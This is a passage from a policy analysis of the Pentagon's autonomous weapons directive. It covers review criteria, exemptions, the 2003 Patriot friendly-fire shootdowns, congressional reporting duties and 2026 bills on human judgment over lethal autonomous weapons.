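| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Tests of the weapon, its displays, its doctrine and its training have demonstrated this |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish attacks within limits that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
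| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
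| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the weapon and switch its functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The first column covers plans and designs, and the second mostly covers evidence. Reviewers must consider the limits on time and area and the risk of hitting non-targets when the weapon is still a design, but neither is listed separately at the later stage, when they have test results. Reviewers would presumably still raise both under the law of war or realistic testing, but it would be safer to list them at both stages.

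None of the points includes a number. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive leaves the research under secretary to develop minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. One set of reviewers could therefore accept one error in every 100 attacks and their successors could insist on one in 10,000, and both would comply with the directive. A single number would not suit both a torpedo and a tank-hunting drone, but the department could require reviewers to record the error rate they accepted for each weapon.

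The AI item depends on offices outside the review. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps teach staff to follow its guidelines. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to the GAO audit that NPR covered. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so the figure does not show how often weapons fail senior review. Still, a project whose official did not know this would have trouble passing the fielding stage, which requires a monitoring regime to be in place already.

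A weapon that the department buys ready-made may get only one of the two reviews. The directive requires both for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. If a company has already developed a drone with its own money, the text seems to require approval only before fielding, when the design is expensive to change.

### Changes that send a weapon back

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new pair of reviews if it differs substantially from the original in any of five respects:

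- its algorithms
- the missions it is for
- the environments in which it will operate
- the targets it will attack
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use

The difference must also be large enough to put the new version outside "the scope of what was previously approved", so the wording of the first approval matters a great deal. Suppose the reviewers approve a drone to attack one model of tank in open desert. Using it in a forest, or against rocket launchers, probably requires a new review. If they had approved the same drone for "armoured vehicles on land", the approval would cover the forest and might cover the launchers too. A service that expects to make frequent updates to its weapon therefore has good reason to ask for broad wording.

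An enemy can also change the conditions assumed when a drone was approved. If reviewers assumed that the enemy had no decoys and it later fields thousands of inflatable tanks, the expected countermeasures are different. But the rule refers to modified versions, so it does not clearly require a new review of an unmodified drone facing new decoys. The directive instead handles that case through monitoring and further tests.

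Adding autonomy to an ordinary weapon also requires review. If engineers change a semi-autonomous drone so that it no longer needs the operator's approval, they have made an unreviewed autonomous weapon, even if the software change is small. An unreviewed autonomous weapon that predates the review process needs approval if it is modified, unless an exemption covers the new version. If it isn't modified, it can apparently stay in service, because it is already past both points at which approval is due.

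Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, engineers must check that software changes have not damaged critical safety features. The CRS primer notes that this requirement covers changes made by machine learning.

### Three weapons on the flow chart

Under the directive's flow chart, a weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process if a previous approval covers it, if it is only for semi-autonomous use, or if it meets any of the other exemptions. Any other weapon needs approval from the senior reviewers. If the reviewers refuse, it must not be developed or fielded.

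For example, the Navy might want a new automatic gun for its destroyers. No earlier approval covers the gun, and it has a mode in which it picks its own targets, so it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. It is exempt because an operator supervises it and it protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles.

If the Navy also wants the gun to select and fire on small boats by itself, that mode probably needs senior review. A boat is materiel, but one that takes ten minutes to arrive is hardly a time-critical threat unless there are dozens of them. The gun would certainly need review if it were to aim at the people in the boat.

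If the Navy put a similar gun on an uncrewed patrol boat, with an operator watching from shore, the exemption for crewed platforms would not apply because nobody is aboard. The gun would still be exempt, though, because the directive also exempts weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vessels. Under the 2012 version, it would have needed review.

The exemption covers only supervised weapons, but the operator on shore can stop the gun only while the radio link works. If the gun is designed to hold fire whenever it loses contact, it keeps its exemption, but if it keeps shooting, it is hard to call it supervised, and the boat should go to the reviewers. The flow chart has no question about losing the link, so an official could easily answer yes on the assumption that the link works and never consider what happens without it.

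Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for any tank of one model and destroys what it finds. The drone would need both reviews because it has no previous approval, is not semi-autonomous, is not defensive, and uses lethal force. Before formal development, the Army would have to show the reviewers how the drone stays within its area, how it distinguishes the tank from a combine harvester, and how engineers will test it against camouflage and jamming. Before fielding, the Army would have to show them the test results. If the Army later retrained the drone to find artillery, the drone would probably have to go through both reviews again.

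The same drone is exempt at the chart's first question if its operator must select each tank. Adding an approval button is the easiest way for a programme manager in a hurry to avoid senior review. That may be a good result if the operator checks each target carefully before approving it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The defensive exemption is based on the idea that supervised weapons of this kind are familiar and reasonably safe. The strongest evidence against that idea comes from the performance of the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, during the invasion of Iraq.

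On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

A British military board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, attributed the loss of the Tornado to several failures. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq had. The equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had apparently failed. The battery had no voice or data link to its headquarters, which might have told it what was flying nearby. Its crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms, and had about a minute to decide. They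 fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

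Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. If errors were equally likely on every flight, a test programme of 500 flights would have had roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of producing at least one such error. Reviewers could therefore have approved the weapon after reading an accurate test report that showed no friendly-fire incidents.

Under the 2023 directive, a new weapon like the Patriot would almost certainly be exempt from senior approval. Its operators can intervene, it fires at materiel, it defends places with people in them, and its targets arrive fast. The Tornado's crew would not have affected the exemption, because an aircraft counts as materiel. Soldiers decided to fire at the Tornado, so the battery may have been operating in what the directive would now call a semi-autonomous mode, which is also exempt.

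Senior review might not have saved the three airmen. The missing data link and unsuitable training arose in a particular deployment, years after any approval that would have preceded fielding. The directive's general requirements for testing, training and displays also apply to exempt weapons, and they address several of the faults that the two inquiries found. But the exemption has no condition about who else is in the area. It covers both a destroyer in open ocean, which can treat almost anything approaching it at 900 kilometres an hour as hostile, and a battery beside a busy air base, which cannot. The department could keep the exemption but require evidence that any weapon that will operate among friendly aircraft can distinguish them from threats when their identification equipment fails.

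Friendly fire was also the first subject Gallego (2026) raised in his letter to Hegseth about the coming revision. He asked how the new version would prevent such incidents involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or software that recommends targets. He added a danger that neither inquiry had to consider. An enemy has a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians or allied troops in a country that hosts US forces, because that country might then close its bases or airspace. Defensive weapons around overseas bases are obvious targets for this, and many of them will be exempt from senior approval.

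### The record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through senior review. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, which Human Rights Watch (2023) cites, also found that no weapon was known to have gone through it.

Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the deputy secretary had waived the requirement for any that did. Two other explanations seem at least as likely. The services may have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous, which was easier to do because "specific target groups" was undefined until 2023. Or they may have proposed no autonomous weapons, because many officials wrongly believed that the directive banned them and those who knew better faced what Allen called an "incredibly rigorous"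 process. The statement also doesn't cover older weapons such as the Patriot, which entered service long before the review existed.

The department has said less since then. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, an official told campaign groups that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson gave the same answer by email that September. When asked again, the spokesperson gave no reason for the silence and would not say whether it was now official policy.

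In a partial exception, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet at a conference in August 2023 that "we have started that process", that the details were classified and that the department was putting the new version's rigour into practice. This most likely meant that at least one weapon had entered review, but it could also have referred to setting up the working group. The official did not indicate whether the reviewers had approved anything.

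The department had a reason to start, because that same month its deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the plan might bring forward decisions on lethal autonomous weapons. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, thought the revised directive seemed designed to ease the way for autonomous weapons by making the steps to approval clearer. A clear procedure does make approval easier to get, but it also makes skipped steps easier to notice, provided that people outside the department can see the procedure.

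Nobody outside the Defense Department can tell which weapons it has treated as needing senior approval and which as exempt. By June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied its autonomous weapons directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No official has publicly named a weapon that passed or failed senior review. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy would like to know which American drones can fight without a radio link. But the department has not released even the number of reviews each year, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

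### What 2026 has changed so far

No revised directive has been published since the White House order of June 2026, so the approvers, exemptions and criteria from January 2023 are still the latest public ones. Gallego asked what would protect troops and civilians if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left less room for human judgment, and he requested a reply by 26 June.

The ordinary process of testing and buying is the main check on a weapon that is exempt from senior review. Hegseth's counter-drone memo, which Vincent covered in November, aims to reform that process for weapons that shoot down drones. An automatic gun that guards a staffed base against drone swarms fits the defensive exemption almost perfectly, so the department can considerably reduce scrutiny of such a gun without changing the directive.

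## What existing law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress

Each December from 2023 to 2025, Congress passed a law requiring the secretary of defense to report on Directive 3000.09. None of these laws lets Congress stop a weapon. The reports go to the "congressional defense committees", which a note in Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The laws do not require the department to tell anyone else, including the committees that handle foreign affairs.

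### The three duties

Congress enacted *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) eleven months after the directive's last revision. A year later, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* required an annual report. In December 2025, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* amended that reporting requirement and also required notice of waivers.

| | Section 251: changes to the directive | Section 1066: annual report | Section 1061: waivers |
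|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The department modifies Directive 3000.09 | The calendar | An official issues a waiver under the directive |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 31 December each year, starting in 2025 | 30 days after the waiver |
| Recipients | The defence committees | The defence committees | The defence committees |
| Contents | What changed and why | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that are approved, excused by waiver, under review or not approved | The reasons, the weapon or technology, and how long the waiver should last |
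| Form | A briefing, with no rule on classification | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Written and unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
| Expiry | None | 31 December 2029 | None |

The law requires the department to brief the committees after it changes the directive, so they have no right to see a draft. This requirement covers only Directive 3000.09 itself, whereas the other two laws also cover any successor. If the department cancelled the directive and put its rules in a new one with a different number, an official could argue that no briefing was due. Adding "or successor directive" to the law would prevent that argument.

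The law does not require a briefing on changes to documents other than the directive. The White House memorandum of June 2026 orders the department to update "all relevant policies and guidance", and changes to testing or acquisition guidance could matter as much to an autonomous weapon as changes to the directive. The memorandum also orders a yearly review, which will require a briefing only if it changes the directive.

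Section 1066 calls for a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapons, but none of the four lists it requires covers deployment. The department does not have to list how many weapons it has fielded, where they are or whether anyone has used them. The section's opening words may require more than the lists, but the department could probably provide only the lists if it wanted to disclose little. The secretary also decided how far back the first report should go.

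The section does not define "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A secretary who reserved the term for unsupervised weapons, as the Congressional Research Service does, could leave a supervised weapon off the list even if it had gone through senior review. The better reading is that Congress meant any lethal weapon the directive treats as autonomous, because every list refers to the directive's procedures.

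The requirement to notify Congress of waivers is permanent law, in section 130g of title 10. (The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* has a footnote warning that another section has the same number.) Its main weakness is that it covers only the issue of a waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the department can extend a waiver beyond the expected period without telling Congress, and that the extended waiver might not appear in later annual reports because each covers only the time since the last one. They propose a new notice for every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. The White House memorandum is stricter about a different kind of exception. It limits agencies to a year at a time when they keep a contractor they would otherwise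 have to drop.

### Whether exempt weapons escape the annual report

Under the original wording of section 1066, a weapon exempt from senior review appears on none of the four lists, because senior officials do not approve, review or reject it, and it needs no waiver. The section does not cover semi-autonomous weapons at all.

The December 2025 amendment makes it less clear whether the Pentagon must report autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior officials' review, such as a destroyer's supervised gun. Congress inserted the words "any legal review" into the requirements to list waivers, weapons under review and weapons not approved. Military lawyers review new weapons even when senior officials do not, so the gun may now belong in the report while the lawyers are reviewing it or if they reject it.

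However, Congress did not add legal review to the list of approved weapons. Once the lawyers clear the gun, it drops out of the report, and the committees could lose track of it just as it becomes available for use. The department could also dispute that the gun must be listed even during legal review. The lists cover reviews "under" Directive 3000.09, and the department could say that its lawyers examine exempt weapons under Directive 5000.01, its general acquisition policy. The U.S. Code cites that policy for the legal review of cyber weapons.

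The same amendment requires the Pentagon to list any weapons whose legal review was waived. The directive does not let officials waive that review, so the list should be empty every year, and any entry would be alarming.

### One drone from the laboratory to the battlefield

Suppose the Army develops the tank-hunting drone quickly, and the senior reviewers approve it at both stages. The last column of the table covers an otherwise identical drone that is semi-autonomous because its operator must mark each tank.

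| Date | Step | Drone that selects its own targets | Drone whose operator marks each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A laboratory tests a prototype | No notice | No notice |
| March 2027 | Formal development begins | Senior officials have approved it; no notice | No senior review; no notice |
| 31 December 2027 | Annual report | The report may omit it | The report omits it |
| February 2028 | The Army fields the drone | Senior officials have approved it; no notice | No senior review; no notice |
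| April 2028 | First attack | No notice under the three laws | No notice under the three laws |
| 31 December 2028 | Annual report | **Congress learns of the drone** and the date of approval | The report omits it |

The report for 2027 may omit the autonomous drone because Section 1066 covers weapons that officials have approved "for use", and in March 2027 they approved this one only for development. On a strict reading, the drone does not belong on the list of weapons under review either, because its review was over by December. A secretary who wanted to be helpful would include it anyway. If the review had still been under way on 31 December, the report would have had to include the drone.

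Congress may therefore learn of the drone eight months after its first attack. If development took three years instead of one, the Army would field the drone in 2030, after the annual reporting requirement had expired, and the committees might never receive formal notice.

If the deputy secretary waived the review before fielding in February 2028, the Pentagon would have to tell the committees by late March, about nine months sooner than if the drone had passed. That priority is right, since a weapon that skipped review deserves attention first, but it means Congress learns later about weapons that take the ordinary route.

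None of the three laws requires the department to tell Congress about the semi-autonomous drone, however many the Army buys, though Congress could find out from budget documents, a hearing or the manufacturer's advertising. If a software update in June 2028 let the drone choose which tanks to attack, the drone would need senior review and should then appear in that December's report. Both the review and the report depend on the Army recognising that the update made the drone fully autonomous.

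### Faster notice of raids, cyber weapons and arms sales

Congress requires much quicker notice of some other military activities. Under section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as published in August 2025, the secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation". The term covers operations to kill or capture particular individuals, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and rescues from hostile forces. The department must also tell the committees at least 14 days before it changes its procedures for these notices, whereas it has until 30 days after a change to Directive 3000.09 to report it.

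This law could occasionally apply to the use of an autonomous weapon. If a destroyer's gun fires on incoming missiles, that may count as an operation in self-defence, which would require the Navy to notify the committees. But the law does not require the Navy to disclose in the notice that the gun selected its own targets. An attack by the tank-hunting drone during an ordinary offensive would fall outside the definition.

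The original 2013 law required only prompt notice and did not cover operations in theatres of major hostilities. Congress added the 48-hour deadline in 2016 and removed an exclusion for Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq in 2021. Congress has also added a provision a year to the laws on autonomous weapons, so their present gaps may not last.

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets a separate 48-hour rule for notifying Congress of cyber operations. It covers operations against a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities, if officials judge at least one of several risks to be medium or high. These risks include collateral effects, political retaliation and unwanted detection. The secretary can also bring other operations under the rule by designating them as sensitive. Unlike this risk-based rule, the annual report on autonomous weapons depends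 on which procedure a weapon went through.

Section 396 covers cyber weapons themselves. Every quarter the secretary must send the committees the "aggregated" results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons, and must report the use of any approved one within 48 hours. Both cyber laws exempt covert action and training exercises to which the affected countries have consented. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, but Congress has a right to prompt notice of their use that it lacks for an armed drone that chooses its own targets. The reports on autonomous weapons are stronger in one respect, because they must list individual systems, while the aggregated cyber results could be little more than totals.

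None of these notices comes before the event. The closest model for advance notice is the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the president to formally notify Congress before offering a large arms sale to a foreign government. The waiting period is normally 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies, and the president can skip it by declaring an emergency. Congress could therefore learn of a large sale of tank-hunting drones to a foreign army before anyone signs the contract, but learn of the US Army's own drones up to a year after they are approved.

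Advance notice gives Congress time to object to an arms sale, but Congress may still be unable to stop it. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

### After a notice arrives

The Pentagon does not have to delay a weapon while a committee reads about it. Members can ask for a briefing, write to the secretary, call officials to a hearing, or have the GAO investigate. They can subpoena documents if the Pentagon refuses, although the majority party usually controls that decision. Congress can also restrict funding or change the law.

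The annual report is due by 31 December, when Congress has usually just finished the year's NDAA. A committee that objects to something in the report may therefore have to wait about a year for the next act, though it can try to restrict funds sooner through an appropriations bill. A waiver notice can arrive at any time, so it may reach the committees while they are still drafting the NDAA.

Letters are quicker but carry no legal force. Gallego gave Hegseth two weeks to answer six sets of questions, several of which went well beyond what the three laws cover. He asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons based in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation working on such weapons, had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

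Republicans make such requests too. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Hegseth to brief congressional staff within 60 days on a new committee meant to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. Congress had required the department to set up the committee by 1 April. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed, though the department was not required to announce it. They think sustained interest from even a few members of Congress can keep such a body from becoming a formality.

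A GAO audit can uncover information the department would never list. An audit of exempt weapons could compare the department's exemption records with what the weapons can do.

### What is known about compliance

DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that the annual report had to be unclassified. That could help public transparency, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report, and the department can move sensitive details to the classified annex.

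The first report was due on 31 December 2025, but public accounts from the following months don't show whether the committees received it. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in March 2026 without mentioning a report. Basumallik and colleagues discussed all three duties in July and cited no report or waiver notice.

This is weak evidence that the department failed to comply, because it could have delivered a report that the committees did not release, or one with four empty lists. Still, the unclassified format has done little for the public so far. The second report is due on 31 December 2026, and the committees could settle the question by releasing the unclassified part or confirming that it arrived.

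Even less information is available about changes to the directive. If the department had issued its update on the White House's deadline of 3 September, the briefing would have been due by 3 October, but a briefing may not produce a public document. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is marked "Cleared for public release", but section 251 does not require the next version to be public.

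### Reporting or prior approval

One argument for requiring reports instead of prior approval is speed. A military that needs a new drone in weeks cannot wait for both chambers to debate it, and most members lack the technical staff to judge whether a seeker can tell a tank from a tractor. According to Vincent's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023), the members who negotiated the 2024 act expected autonomous systems to become "more essential and widespread" and wanted the department to decide how to govern them. Prior approval could also weaken accountability, because members who had voted for a weapon would be slower to investigate it after an accident.

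A committee veto over individual weapons, like the one the Bundestag's budget committee has over large contracts, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a bill and sending it to the president to sign or veto. Congress could require a separate statute for each weapon, but that would be extremely slow.

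Reporting works badly if it comes too late or omits important weapons. The Pentagon decides which weapons are autonomous, and its reports leave out those it classes as semi-autonomous, including any it classes wrongly. Committees that rely on the Pentagon's lists can check how it treated the weapons it recognised as autonomous, but not the ones it missed. Prior approval would have the same problem if it relied on the same classification.

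A short waiting period would avoid most of the objections to prior approval. Congress could require notice 14 days before the department fields an approved autonomous weapon, with an exception for emergencies, and the department would still make the decision. The delay would be short compared with the months or years of development. Congress could also improve reporting by replacing the fixed date in December with a notice 30 days after each senior approval, much as another part of the 2026 act requires briefings on AI assessments within 30 days of important milestones.

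Neither change would reveal anything about exempt weapons. The department could give the committees a yearly count of those weapons under each exemption and a classified list of the autonomous ones. It should already have most of this information in its exemption records.

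## Thresholds proposed in Congress in 2026

Between March and July 2026, members of Congress introduced at least six bills to limit autonomous weapons, and the armed services committees of both chambers added provisions on military AI to their drafts of the annual defence act. Most of the drafters took their definitions from the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and changed a few words. One change could require senior officials to review most new guided missiles. Another would exempt many defensive weapons from the rules on human judgment in the same bill.

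### The bills and the committee drafts

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first of these bills, S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, on 17 March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Other uses of AI in such weapons would have to follow the 2023 directive.

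Democrats introduced four more Senate bills within a week in June. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions. Mark Kelly of Arizona, working with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would require the Pentagon's test director to certify some weapons before they are fielded. Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would keep the Pentagon's review procedure but apply it to more weapons.

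The fourth bill, S. 4707, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, had the best prospects. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence, introduced it on 8 June. According to Liang, the Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted the text into its draft of the defence act, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) fits that account. Section 1647 of the draft has the same heading as the main part of the Coons-Reed bill, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force, probably contains the text from Kelly's bill.

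Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Tom Barrett (R-Michigan) introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, probably H.R. 9729, on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. In its draft of the defence act, the House Armed Services Committee instead told the Pentagon to extend its own directive to mission-planning software.

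### Two weapons to test the wording

A hypothetical drone and missile-defence battery illustrate how much the texts differ. In manual mode, the drone films vehicles and attacks only the one its operator marks. In automatic mode, it would attack any tank it found of a particular model, but the Army does not plan to use that mode, and a software lock keeps it off.

The battery guards an American air base next to a foreign city. It selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself while soldiers watch, ready to stop it.

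| Text | Who decides, and when | The drone | The battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive | Three senior officials, before formal development and before fielding | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Slotkin | Pentagon officials, under the 2023 directive | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Gillibrand | The secretary for excepted weapons, Congress for all others | Certification to Congress | Certification to Congress |
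| Kelly | The test director, before fielding | Probably needs certification | Unclear |
| Schiff | The same officials as under the directive, at the same two points | Needs review | Needs review |
| Coons and Reed | One under secretary, before prototyping or formal development and before fielding | Needs review | Exempt |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | The people using the weapon, at each lethal use | Allowed with human oversight | Exempt |

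### How each text classifies the drone

The 2023 directive probably exempts the drone because nobody intends to use the automatic mode. Slotkin's bill would probably exempt it too, because the bill doesn't define an autonomous weapon and relies on the directive. The bill cites the version dated 25 January 2023, so AI in autonomous weapons would still have to follow that text even if the Pentagon's overdue update loosened or improved the rules.

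Slotkin's requirement of "supervision" is also stricter than the directive, which lets the Pentagon approve lethal weapons that nobody supervises. If the Army unlocked the drone's automatic mode and sent it beyond radio range, its attacks would probably be illegal under her proposal without a waiver.

Kelly's bill uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but requires certification only for those "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". The phrase "without human supervision" excludes weapons that need a supervisor. The word "capable" could still cover the drone, because it can select and engage targets on its own once someone removes the lock. The bill does not specify whether a locked function counts as a capability, and a manufacturer would argue that it does not.

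The largest change in the Senate bills comes from the word "or" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive defines such a weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets by itself, while Schiff's definition requires only that it can "identify, select, or engage" them. For example, if a pilot marks a ship and fires a missile that steers itself to the ship, the missile is autonomous under Schiff's definition because it engages the target without further help, even though it does not select it. The missile is also semi-autonomous under another definition in the same bill, because the pilot chose the ship.

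That overlap nearly cancels one of Schiff's exemptions. His bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review only if they lack the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". The pilot's missile has that capability, because engaging a target is enough to meet the definition. The bill covers only weapons that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets or courses of action, so it might not cover an old missile with a simple seeker, but it would cover a new one that recognises ships by their shape. Replacing "or" with "and" in the definition would restore the exemption for the missile, while the drone would still need review because of its automatic mode.

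Schiff also omits the directive's clause on missiles that lock on after launch, which Gillibrand keeps. Without it, an official would have to use the general definition to decide whether a crew that fires such a missile at a distant frigate has selected the target.

Schiff's proposal would restore the 2012 rule that if a drone loses its radio link, it may attack only targets a person has already chosen. This would stop the Army from using the automatic mode for its most attractive use, fighting through jamming. But the 2012 rule mentioned only individual targets and specific groups, and Schiff adds "general classes or specific types of targets". This addition could backfire because it implies that an operator can select a whole class in advance. An officer might order an attack on every tank of one model and claim that any attacks made after the link failed complied with the rule.

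Like the directive, Gillibrand's bill has an exception for semi-autonomous weapons with no mode "intended" to work autonomously, so the ban does not cover the drone. However, the secretary of defense must certify that every excepted weapon meets a list of conditions, including legal review, realistic testing and limits on time and area, and must send Congress the certification at least 30 days before fielding. The literal wording covers every guided missile that the directive calls semi-autonomous, so the secretary would have to certify even missiles already in service before anyone could use them. Gillibrand probably did not intend that, and limiting the certification to weapons that can select their own targets would avoid it.

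The bills by Gillibrand and Kelly also don't exclude mines. Naval mines fit their definitions of an autonomous weapon, so Gillibrand's bill would ban them and Kelly's would require the test director to certify new ones. Coons and Reed avoided this by copying the directive's exclusion of mines.

Coons and Reed define an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, with no exemption based on what its users intend. The drone therefore needs review even if the Army never unlocks the automatic mode. Their test is the clearest of the capability tests, although it depends on what "can" means for a function that software has disabled. The test also gives the Army less reason to add a manual mode.

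According to Axios, the House bill by Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means that oversight alone would be enough. The Army could unlock the automatic mode and let the drone choose which tanks to attack while a soldier watched but did not approve each shot.

### The battery and the exemptions for defence

Under Kelly's bill, whether the battery needs certification depends on how officials read "capable of". The battery seems to fall outside the requirement because soldiers supervise it. But it would fire in the same way if they left the room, and on that reading it is capable of working without supervision, as is almost every supervised weapon. A closing clause protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision from being prohibited, but not from having to be certified. If Kelly wanted to exempt such weapons,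 "designed to operate without human supervision" would be clearer.

Schiff's proposal keeps the directive's exemption from review for supervised weapons that defend places with people in them, except where the weapon's engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". A missile-defence battery would therefore need review beside a city but not in an empty desert. A battery that can reach 50 kilometres in every direction covers about 7,850 square kilometres. Most areas of that size on land contain a town, power station or hospital, so most land-based missile defence would probably need review.

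This would address part of what went wrong with the Patriot in 2003, when batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, because reviewers would have to consider the surroundings as well as the weapon. But Schiff asks them to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, which doesn't cover friendly military aircraft such as the British Tornado that was shot down. Adding "and friendly forces" would cover that error.

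Schiff's exception does not cover weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so a robot boat with an automatic gun could enter a crowded harbour without senior review. A gun on a crewed ship beside it might need that review. Gillibrand's proposal would drop the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, making the robot boat's gun illegal unless Congress approved it.

Gillibrand would also narrow the directive's vague term "local defense" to the defence of a specific area or valuable asset for a specific period. She defines a materiel target as a military object that "does not include an individual". This clearly prevents the gun from aiming at sailors, but not from aiming at a manned aircraft, since her list of materiel includes military aircraft. A separate exception covers "interception of surface-to-air missiles", which may be a drafting mistake. Armies fire those missiles at aircraft, so the exception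 would help a bomber defend itself but not a battery that defends a city against ballistic missiles.

The Coons-Reed bill loosens the directive's exemption. The directive's version covers the defence of staffed installations and platforms with people aboard, while the bill's covers any supervised weapon that intercepts a time-critical or saturation attack on anything, including an empty warehouse. More importantly, the directive exempts a weapon only from senior review, while the bill also exempts it from the general duties on human judgment, accuracy and testing. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, as would the directive for as long as the Pentagon kept it. Limiting the bill's exemptions to the review would fix this.

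The Coons-Reed bill is also stricter than the directive because it does not exempt autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Under the bill, the under secretary would have to review a jammer that chooses which radar to jam, but not a battery that fires missiles.

The House bill exempts missile-defence systems, according to Axios. If the final wording does the same, it would exempt those systems whatever they fire at. The Patriot, for example, is a missile-defence system, but in 2003 it killed people flying aircraft. Exempting only the interception of missiles would be safer. An amendment by Barrett concerned offensive lethal force, and the word "offensive" could cause a similar problem, because a commander could describe a strike on an enemy launcher as defence.

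### One approver, three or Congress

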